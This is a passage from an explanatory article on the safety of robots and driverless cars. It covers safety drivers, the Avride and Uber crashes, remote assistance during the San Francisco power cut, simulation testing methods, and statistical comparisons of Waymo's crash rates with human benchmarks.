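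Suppose a robot holds a bottle in a position where, if dropped, the bottle would hit a person with probability 0.3 and the harm would have a severity of 10. With w at 1, that position adds 3 to the cost. Holding the bottle over a rug, where a drop would certainly cause damage of severity 2, adds only 2.

P is calculated as if the failure had already happened, so a robot whose grip fails every day takes the same route as one whose grip fails every ten years, unless the developer changes w. Like the collision penalty in a reward function, w sets how much weight harm gets.

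The researchers tested the calculation on a simulated robot arm that moved an object across a table by one of four routes. They set the severity by hand, at 10 for some objects on the table and 2 for others. They simulated each route 60 times, with a 25% chance that the arm would drop the object.

| Route | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.35 | 1.91 | 3.33 |
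| 2 | 1.28 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 1.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 0.24 | 2.19 | 0.27 |

The predictions correctly identified the safest route and the most harmful one. But route 2 has the lowest total cost, even though it caused 14 times as much harm in simulation as route 3 and required only 6% less movement. One likely reason is that the software estimates P from how far the carried object overlaps with things below it when seen from above, which ignores where a dropped object might bounce or roll. Each route also had only about 15 drops, so a few bad ones could have raised its average considerably.

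Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs to know what every object is and how easily it would be damaged. Their simulator can also shut down joints or corrupt sensor readings, but this experiment covered only dropped objects. The results show that planning for failure is feasible, but not yet that the method would protect a person in a real home.

### The safety driver

Developers who don't yet trust the software to handle its own failures can put a safety driver in the car. The job is harder than ordinary driving in one respect, because the person has to stay alert while doing almost nothing. The safety driver in Kendall's experiment initially had to step in every few metres. But if the software needs help only once in 10,000 miles, a safety driver who covers 100 miles per shift will step in about once every 100 shifts.

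On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, and relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies. The driver had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact.

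The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

Some robotaxi services still depend on safety drivers. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California had safety drivers in October 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports that Motional announced in December that it had removed them from its cars in Las Vegas.

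### Sixteen Avride crashes

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The automated system was driving in all 16, with a human supervisor in the driver's seat. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

NHTSA reviewed video of each crash. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency wrote that this may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

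In one Dallas crash, a car hit the door of a parked truck and someone suffered a minor injury. In another, a car merged into a van while avoiding a truck. Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that only one case included a note of a supervisor trying to intervene.

Avride said it was aware of the investigation and welcomed the chance to tell the agency more, according to The Autopian's *This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes with safety drivers*. Jones reports that some of the crashes involved other drivers turning into Avride's cars. This doesn't fully answer NHTSA's criticism, since a competent driver often avoids a crash that someone else is about to cause.

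The Autopian speculates that the supervisors may have missed the software's mistakes or not been paying attention. Another explanation, from Avride's August recall notice (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026), is that the software could veer or merge so abruptly that it left the supervisor with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". A car moving sideways at 1 m/s closes a one-metre gap in a second, which is about as long as an attentive person takes to respond. Even a supervisor who watched the road throughout could therefore fail to prevent the crash.

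The recall covered 223 systems. Avride says that the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", but does not say whether a learned component was responsible. Updates that limited such manoeuvres had reached all the affected cars by 27 April, before the investigation opened. A later update warns the supervisor of a possible collision. The recall does not address the other failures in NHTSA's videos, such as hitting stationary objects. It also refers to 21 incidents, rather than the 16 in the agency's opening document, and does not explain the difference.

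Avride had driven more than 2 million autonomous miles by November, according to *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of* (Koetsier, 2026). That total includes miles driven after the period the investigation covers, so dividing the 16 crashes by it would not give a meaningful crash rate.

### Advice and driving from a distance

A car without a safety driver can get help from a human elsewhere. With remote advice, the human answers a question or suggests a path, and the car decides how to act on that. With remote driving, the human controls the car's movements directly.

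According to Waymo's letter, its remote staff advise the car. The car sends them a question, keeps driving or waits for an answer, and usually resolves the problem itself before one arrives. Otherwise the answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo also has a tool that lets specialists move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, the company's staff can, as a last resort, take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph.

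Delays matter most in remote driving. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the driver, the driver takes a second to react and the command takes another quarter of a second to return, a car going 10 mph travels 6.7 metres before the command arrives. Companies' typical one-way delays range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce. Tesla, whose staff can drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph, gave Markey no figure.

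Longer delays are acceptable for remote advice because the car still watches for obstacles and brakes by itself. All seven companies that replied to Markey said their cars would reject dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

### How many robots one person can help

The workload of a remote team depends on how many robots share each operator (k), how many requests each robot makes per hour (r) and how many minutes each request takes (m). The share of the time that operators are busy is

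ρ = k·r·m / 60

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February, or 43 cars per agent. None of the seven companies told Markey how often its cars need help, so the request rate and duration used here are assumptions. With all 3,000 cars on the road, one request per car every two hours and one minute per request, ρ is 0.36, so on average 25 agents are busy and 45 are free. The team reaches its limit when each car makes 1.4 requests an hour.

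Waiting times can stay short even when demand is close to this limit. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, robots wait nine minutes on average for a single operator who is busy 90% of the time. If 70 operators share one queue and are equally busy, the average wait is only about 2.5 seconds, because one of them usually becomes free almost immediately. A company could therefore have excellent response times at 1.26 requests per car per hour, even though an increase of just over a tenth would make the queue grow indefinitely.

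A growing fleet needs more staff or fewer requests per car. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty for its present fleet of 4,000, they could handle at most about one request per car per hour. The company says improvements to its software have substantially reduced requests per mile.

The model fails when one event affects many robots, because their requests no longer arrive independently. If 800 cars request help at once and each request takes one minute, the 45 free agents need almost 18 minutes to answer them all. If the situation is unfamiliar and takes three minutes to assess, they need 53 minutes. Answering all 800 within a minute, even at one minute each, would require 800 free agents, far more than a company would normally keep on duty for a rare event.

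### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused this kind of surge. Many traffic lights went dark after a substation fire left about a third of the city without electricity, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

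The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in requests created a backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped well at first, but that remote staff became overloaded as requests increased towards the evening. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is about two stops per car and at least 53 hours stopped in total. The staffing figure of 70 dates from two months later, so these numbers aren't a direct test of the queue calculation.

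Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes how some cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Video shown to city leaders included fire engines and buses stuck behind them. Waymo acknowledged that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco told the regulator about three events that directly affected the fire department's response, but said its records were incomplete.

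The surge also delayed answers on the telephone line that emergency services use to contact Waymo, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. The overload that left cars in the road therefore made it harder to get them moved. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and staff may need to free such cars in a particular order, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

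Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It also announced a software update to make the cars cross dark junctions more decisively. The update should reduce requests for human checks, but a car will sometimes go ahead where it would previously have waited for one.

After the power cut, Philip Koopman, who criticised the assumptions behind the following-distance formula, argued that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake could disable the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and the cars would then have to find somewhere safe to stop without remote help.

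## Testing in simulation and on closed tracks

Companies have to recreate emergencies in tests to find out, for example, where their cars would stop if an earthquake cut off remote help. The most dangerous conditions can be created only in simulation. Developers usually begin with tests that can't hurt anyone and move towards real traffic as the results improve. After a software change, they should return to the early stages.

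| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Whether new software detects the people and signals in old recordings | How people would have responded to different driving |
| Simulated scenarios | Decisions in dangerous situations, repeated thousands of times | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Closed track | The effect of real brakes, tyres, sensors and delays | The variety of real streets and people |
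| Supervised public operation | Situations that nobody thought to simulate | What the car would have done if the safety driver had not stepped in |
| Unsupervised operation | Whether the car copes with nobody on board, and eventually how often people get hurt | The rate of rare crashes, until the fleet has driven many millions of miles |

When a safety driver intervenes, engineers cannot be sure what the car would have done. If the driver brakes for a cyclist, the car might have braked by itself half a second later. Engineers can load the recording into a simulator and let the software continue without the driver, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist behaves. Unsupervised operation removes this doubt and also exposes problems that small trials miss. The San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's remote staff, which could not have happened in a trial with ten cars.

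### Replay and people who do not react

In the simplest form of replay, the software receives recorded sensor readings, and engineers compare its output with what the original driver did. The output doesn't move the car, so the next reading is always the recorded one. This is a good way to check whether a new version detects a cyclist that the old one missed, but it can't show whether small steering errors would grow. *WorkIng*, a set of driving tests for motorway roadworks, adds that replay can't show the trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car gets (*WorkIng*, 2026), so a planner that stayed safe by barely moving would not stand out.

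In another form of replay, the tested policy controls the car while everybody else follows the recording. Suppose the original car drove at 13 m/s with another car 15 metres behind it. If the tested policy slows to 10 m/s for a cyclist, the recorded car behind continues at 13 m/s and hits it five seconds later, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

Replay can also hide danger. For example, a pedestrian in the recording may have waited at the kerb because the original car did not slow down. If the tested car slows as if to let her cross and then accelerates, she still stays on the kerb in the replay, but in reality she might have stepped out.

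*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios in which a car departs from its recorded path, for example by turning a different way or stopping. When the other road users still followed their recorded paths, at least one collided with the car in 83% of the scenarios. The researchers had selected departures that would cause a conflict, so replay is misleading less often than this in general.

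They also tried learned models of other road users, which can react. The best of these reduced collisions in which the other road users were at fault from 0.98 to 0.14 per scenario. When the same model also controlled the tested car, the figure was 0.01, because the model could coordinate everyone's movements. A developer who tests a car among such models therefore still has to check whether the car or the simulated traffic caused each collision.

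For this reason, some researchers still use replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among road users who react but tests it with replay, so that errors in the simulated traffic do not affect the score. *DriveE2E* (2025) also replays real movements and warns that reactive models can be unstable or unrealistic.

### Waiting for rare crashes

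*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the human crash rate at 1.86 per million miles. At that rate, test cars would have to drive about 54 million miles to have 100 crashes, which is enough to measure the rate to within roughly 10%. A hundred cars that each drove 200 miles a day would need more than seven years to cover that distance.

Showing at the 95% confidence level that software is no worse than a human driver would take 1.6 million miles without a crash. One crash would raise the requirement to about 2.6 million miles. Testing in a simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic would take just as many miles, most of them uneventful.

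Importance sampling shortens the test by simulating dangerous events more often than they occur and then correcting for this:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ)·C(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

Here n is the number of simulated drives, and C is 1 if a drive ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is the natural probability of drive x, and q(x) is its probability in the test. The weight W is small for drives that the test makes artificially common.

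Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars in one drive in 10,000. A developer simulates 1,000 drives and puts the child in half of them. The car crashes in 50 runs, all with the child. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated natural rate is

50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

or one crash in 100,000 drives. Without importance sampling, the developer would have had to simulate about five million drives to see 50 crashes.

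The method works badly when the developer is wrong about which situations are dangerous. In the example, drives without the child have a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate from one in 100,000 to about one in 500. But the test would probably miss such crashes. If the car also crashed in one in 50,000 drives without the child, the 500 runs of this kind would have only a 1% chance of including a crash, and the estimate would usually be a third of the true rate.

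Real traffic involves many decisions by many people, so the weight becomes the product of the ratios at each step. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Michigan method that identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash at each moment and makes only that vehicle's dangerous actions more common. To estimate which actions are dangerous, the method uses a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. According to Sun and colleagues, it speeds up crash rate estimation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. It should work best for software that has trouble in the same situations as people. Software that fails where a human would not may crash in drives with large weights, which makes the estimate noisy.

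### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for situations in which the robot fails, but doesn't estimate how often it fails. To test how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in front of it, for example, a program might try several gaps and speeds, record how close the two vehicles come, and then try new values near those that produced the closest calls. It repeats this until the vehicles collide.

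If 900 of 1,000 runs in a search for failures end in a collision, the result mostly shows that the search works well. All 900 might be variants of one fault, involving a gap so small that drivers leave it only once in a million times. Some collisions might be impossible for anyone to avoid. To calculate a crash rate from these failures, a developer would need to know how often each one occurs in ordinary driving and to estimate the failures that the search missed.

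Searches like this are common in research. In *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 studies and found that 87 identified or generated "corner cases", the highest-risk situations. But Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer who tests only unusual situations could overlook failures in ordinary driving.

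### What the Michigan tests found

The Michigan researchers applied their methods to Autoware, an open-source driving system that many research groups use. In *TeraSim*, Sun and colleagues ran about 6,000 simulated drives and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles that they took from Michigan crash data. Both papers report 936 hours of simulation on the same type of cloud computer, so the estimates may not be independent.

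In Part II, the team also tested Autoware on 14 skills, much as a driving test would. They chose between 33 and 99 cases for each skill and ran each case three times. Autoware failed a skill if any run included a collision. It passed six of the 14. The table shows some of the results.

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
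| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% |

In real traffic, Autoware would hit fewer than 79% of the people who cross away from a crosswalk, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult test cases and left out trivial ones. They chose enough cases to certify a skill with 95% confidence. That confidence depends on assuming that software that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. A policy that reacts very differently to two nearly identical situations could pass the tested cases and still fail in situations between them.

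A car can also pass without driving well. When a vehicle cut in, Autoware reacted too cautiously in 81% of runs. Such caution can cause a crash. In *TeraSim*, the car braked to a complete stop after a vehicle cut in, then set off so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it.

Simulating whole laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering vehicle and then stayed stuck. The team reported this to the developers, who fixed it. Elsewhere, the car stopped during a left turn on a green light because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights and predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would keep going.

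At Autoware's simulated rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, a car driving 100 miles a day would crash about twice a week. This rate is good evidence that the tested version was not ready to drive unsupervised. It is only roughly comparable with human crash rates, because the simulator counts crashes caused by other vehicles and light contacts below 5 mph, which people might not report.

The tests also covered only part of the driving task. They took place on one route with a 30 mph limit, in simulated daylight and good weather. The researchers gave the software the exact positions of everything around it, so the estimates leave out crashes caused by a missed pedestrian or a misread signal, and the complete system could do worse.

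Neither number can be used to estimate the crash rate of Waymo's or any other company's fleet, because those companies use different software. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems. Their method doesn't require knowing how the software works, so outsiders could use it to test a commercial system. But for the simulated part, the company would have to provide software that runs in the simulator.

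The US Department of Transportation and the National Science Foundation partly funded the research, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the assessment.

### Real cars on a closed track

The team then took two real cars to Mcity. A Tesla Model 3 running an older version (12.5.5) of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had to respond to a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road. The dummies rode on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over without damaging them. The Tesla used its own cameras and received no information from the researchers.

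The system passed all ten tests, five with each dummy. Five successes in five tests with one dummy are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 45% in similar cases. The researchers only wanted to show that such tests are possible, and ten trials are enough for that.

The other car was a Lincoln running Autoware. It drove on the real track among simulated vehicles, which let the team test real steering and brakes in heavy traffic without risking a real collision. In one run, a simulated vehicle ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still virtually collided with it. As in the simulation, the software received exact positions, so the track tests did not test its cameras or lidar.

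### Learned world models

Engineers who build a conventional simulator must model the shape, appearance and movement of every object. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's sensors would show after a given action. The policy chooses an action in response to the generated images, the model uses that action to generate the next images, and the cycle repeats.

Waymo introduced its world model, which builds on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3, in February 2026. It generates camera and lidar data. Engineers can use written instructions to change the weather or create a new scene, and Waymo shows simulated drives past a tornado and an elephant. Engineers can also change what the car did in a recorded drive, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The announcement has no figures on how often simulated outcomes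 match real ones. Waymo also has no drives of its own to compare with simulations of events its cars have never recorded.

Other developers are working on similar simulators. Wayve, a British self-driving company, says results from early studies of its GAIA-3 model closely match those from real driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. NVIDIA has released the code and weights of its OmniDreams model, so outsiders can test it.

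Small visual errors in a simulator can change a test result. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same planner in scenes where other vehicles cut in, approached or stood still. The results varied with how the simulator drew those vehicles, even though they moved identically. A crash in such a test may therefore happen because the planner misreads a badly drawn car.

Simulated people can also be too good at avoiding collisions. *ReactDrive* (2026) presents a world model whose road users respond to the tested car, and it generated fewer frames that suggested a collision than competing models did. This is an improvement if the other models' road users drive into the car for no reason, but a realistic simulator should sometimes show a crash when the tested car does something dangerous.

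The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a single learned model can be used both to train a policy and to test it. This saves work but weakens the test, because the policy may have learned to rely on the model's errors.

### Checking a simulator against reality

Developers can check a simulator by comparing statistics, such as how often cars brake hard in simulation and on real roads. Waabi, which develops driverless lorries, argues that similar statistics are not enough and that developers should run identical scenarios in simulation and in the real world. Suppose a car fails five of 100 scenarios on a track and five of the same 100 in simulation. The failure rates match, but if the simulated failures are in five different scenarios, the simulator has predicted none of the real failures.

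The Michigan team compared statistics from its simulation with real ones. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. The figures agree partly because the method in Part I adjusts how often simulated drivers fail to notice a nearby vehicle until the crashes resemble the real record. The match provides little evidence of how people would react to an automated car that brakes unexpectedly.

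Researchers who build world models for robot arms usually run the same policies in simulation and reality and compare their success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) did this with six policies in 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight policies. In both studies, a general-purpose AI model judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded.

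A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is useful for choosing the best policy, but it doesn't show that the simulated rates are correct. If three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials and the simulator predicts 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is 1. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. A developer who relied on the simulated scores to approve a robot would overestimate its performance.

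*GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a simulator should also preserve the policies' "risk profile". The risk profile matters more to bystanders than the success rate, which counts dropping a sponge and hitting someone's hand alike as failures.

### Humanoids and service robots

Developers of humanoids and service robots also move from simulation to physical trials, but they usually run few physical trials. The comparison of navigation methods among volunteers included 40 trials per method, and the system that infers safety rules from camera images had 30 trials on a four-legged robot. *Interactive World Simulator* uses 20 starting positions per task. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

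In a larger study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) checked Google DeepMind's video-based simulator against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed tabletop robot. The simulator ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. When the researchers edited the scenes to add unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to pick up would cause the most trouble.

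The researchers then used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. When a person's hand was near a red block and the robot was told to grab the block quickly, its gripper touched the hand. When the robot was told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, it did so without removing the scissors. The researchers saw the same behaviour when they recreated these scenes with real props. As with other adversarial searches, the examples show that the failures can happen but not how often they would happen in a home.

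The simulator also produced errors. In one video, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Each test lasted only eight seconds, and the robot stayed at its table, so the results don't cover a humanoid that loses its balance while carrying something across a room.

Physical tests of a single task can be much larger than those published so far. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone in fewer than one in 10,000 handovers, a developer needs about 30,000 handovers without an injury. The test can use a dummy hand that measures force. At one handover a minute, it takes 500 hours, or about three months for one robot working 40 hours a week. The result would apply only to people who move their hands as the dummy does.

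## What the crash record of deployed robots shows

Driverless taxis have now driven hundreds of millions of miles among people. That is enough to measure how often some kinds of injury happen, but not yet how often deaths happen. By comparison, three months of handovers can test one movement of one robot against a dummy hand.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet is involved in fatal crashes at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives N miles without one is

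P(none) = e^(−rN)

If the true rate is r events per mile, the chance of driving N miles without an event falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N miles without an event, the true rate is therefore below about 3/N at the 95% confidence level, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule also gives an upper limit of about one failure in 1,300 crossings for Starship's 4,000 successful crossings in Tallinn.

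In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule to road deaths. They used a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate than that, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving 200 miles a day each would need 38 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% at the same confidence level takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

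It takes far less driving to test whether a fleet causes fewer common injuries. If human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, 750,000 miles without an injury crash is enough to show that the fleet does better.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. These were still its latest figures in late November. The company compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

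The first result in the summary is 55 fewer crashes, a reduction of 94.82%. Human drivers would therefore be expected to have about 58 crashes (55/0.9482), compared with three for Waymo's cars.

A count as small as three can vary considerably by chance. An exact 95% Poisson interval, the standard calculation for counts of rare events, runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing both ends by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The table repeats this calculation for other outcomes. Its intervals don't include the uncertainty in the benchmark.

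| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

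Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. At the human benchmark of 0.22 such crashes per million miles, about 1.9 would be expected over that distance, and a fleet no safer than people would have none about 15% of the time. By the rule of three, Atlanta's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark.

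A crash in Phoenix shows how quickly such a small total can change. On 16 November 2026, a speeding SUV hit two Waymo cars waiting at a junction, according to Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư, đâm văng 2 xe taxi*. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that one person had life-threatening injuries and two others were hurt. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and counts each of its vehicles separately. If police class the worst injury as serious, this crash could add two to the total. Adding two to the June count would reduce the improvement from 95% to 91%.

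### Correcting for location and missing reports

Crashes are more frequent on some streets than others, so Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to match where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, the right comparison is

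0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8

Without a correction for the mix of streets, a fleet with 2.8 crashes per million miles would look average, even though it crashes 42% less often than people driving on the same mix.

The second correction accounts for crashes that people don't report to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no good estimate of how many of those go unreported.

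Comparisons can also go wrong by mixing crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company reports each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the robotaxis look about 75% worse than they are.

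### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It used crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify left 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies.

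They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% lower.

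This method replaces Waymo's correction for unreported crashes with a subjective judgment about each crash. Teoh and colleagues cautiously counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Their judgments also agree with records of police involvement, which exist for 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they didn't.

Austin was the exception, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate in the paper and 4% higher in IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But this is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark.

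The study also had too few collisions with cyclists and pedestrians to show a difference between Waymo and human drivers. Based on three crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 19% above the human rate, with an uncertainty interval from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo's later, larger count is the main evidence on people outside cars.

Teoh and colleagues criticized the federal reporting system more than the cars. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for this comparison. Several reports can describe the same crash, and companies can redact some or all of the description. The records do not show whether a remote worker advised a car or steered it. The researchers read every description, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

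### Does the choice of benchmark create the result?

The human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's study and 1.27 in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because the IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time.

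The size of the improvement depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Against its own benchmark, Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Against the IIHS benchmark, the same Waymo rate would be only 47% lower. The second comparison is biased against Waymo because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that a person might not report. When Teoh and colleagues applied their own standard to both Waymo and the benchmark, they found a 76% reduction. Waymo had fewer injury crashes in all three comparisons, but none of the percentages is exact.

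Both benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough calculation, if drunk drivers accounted for 30% of the 58 expected serious crashes and hardly any of the miles, the other drivers would have had about 41. Three crashes would still be 93% fewer. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car safe. A car could have a low average crash rate and still regularly run over people whom any attentive driver would see.

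Both studies leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Removing freeways from the human data makes the comparison fairer, but the results still don't apply to freeways. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A safety record from city streets could not have ruled out such a problem.

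The IIHS comparison also includes faster city roads that Waymo's cars may have used less. About 20% of the human crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, so its cars may have driven more at night, when crash rates are higher. Neither study could correct for the time of day with the available mileage data.

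### Can outsiders trust the company's data?

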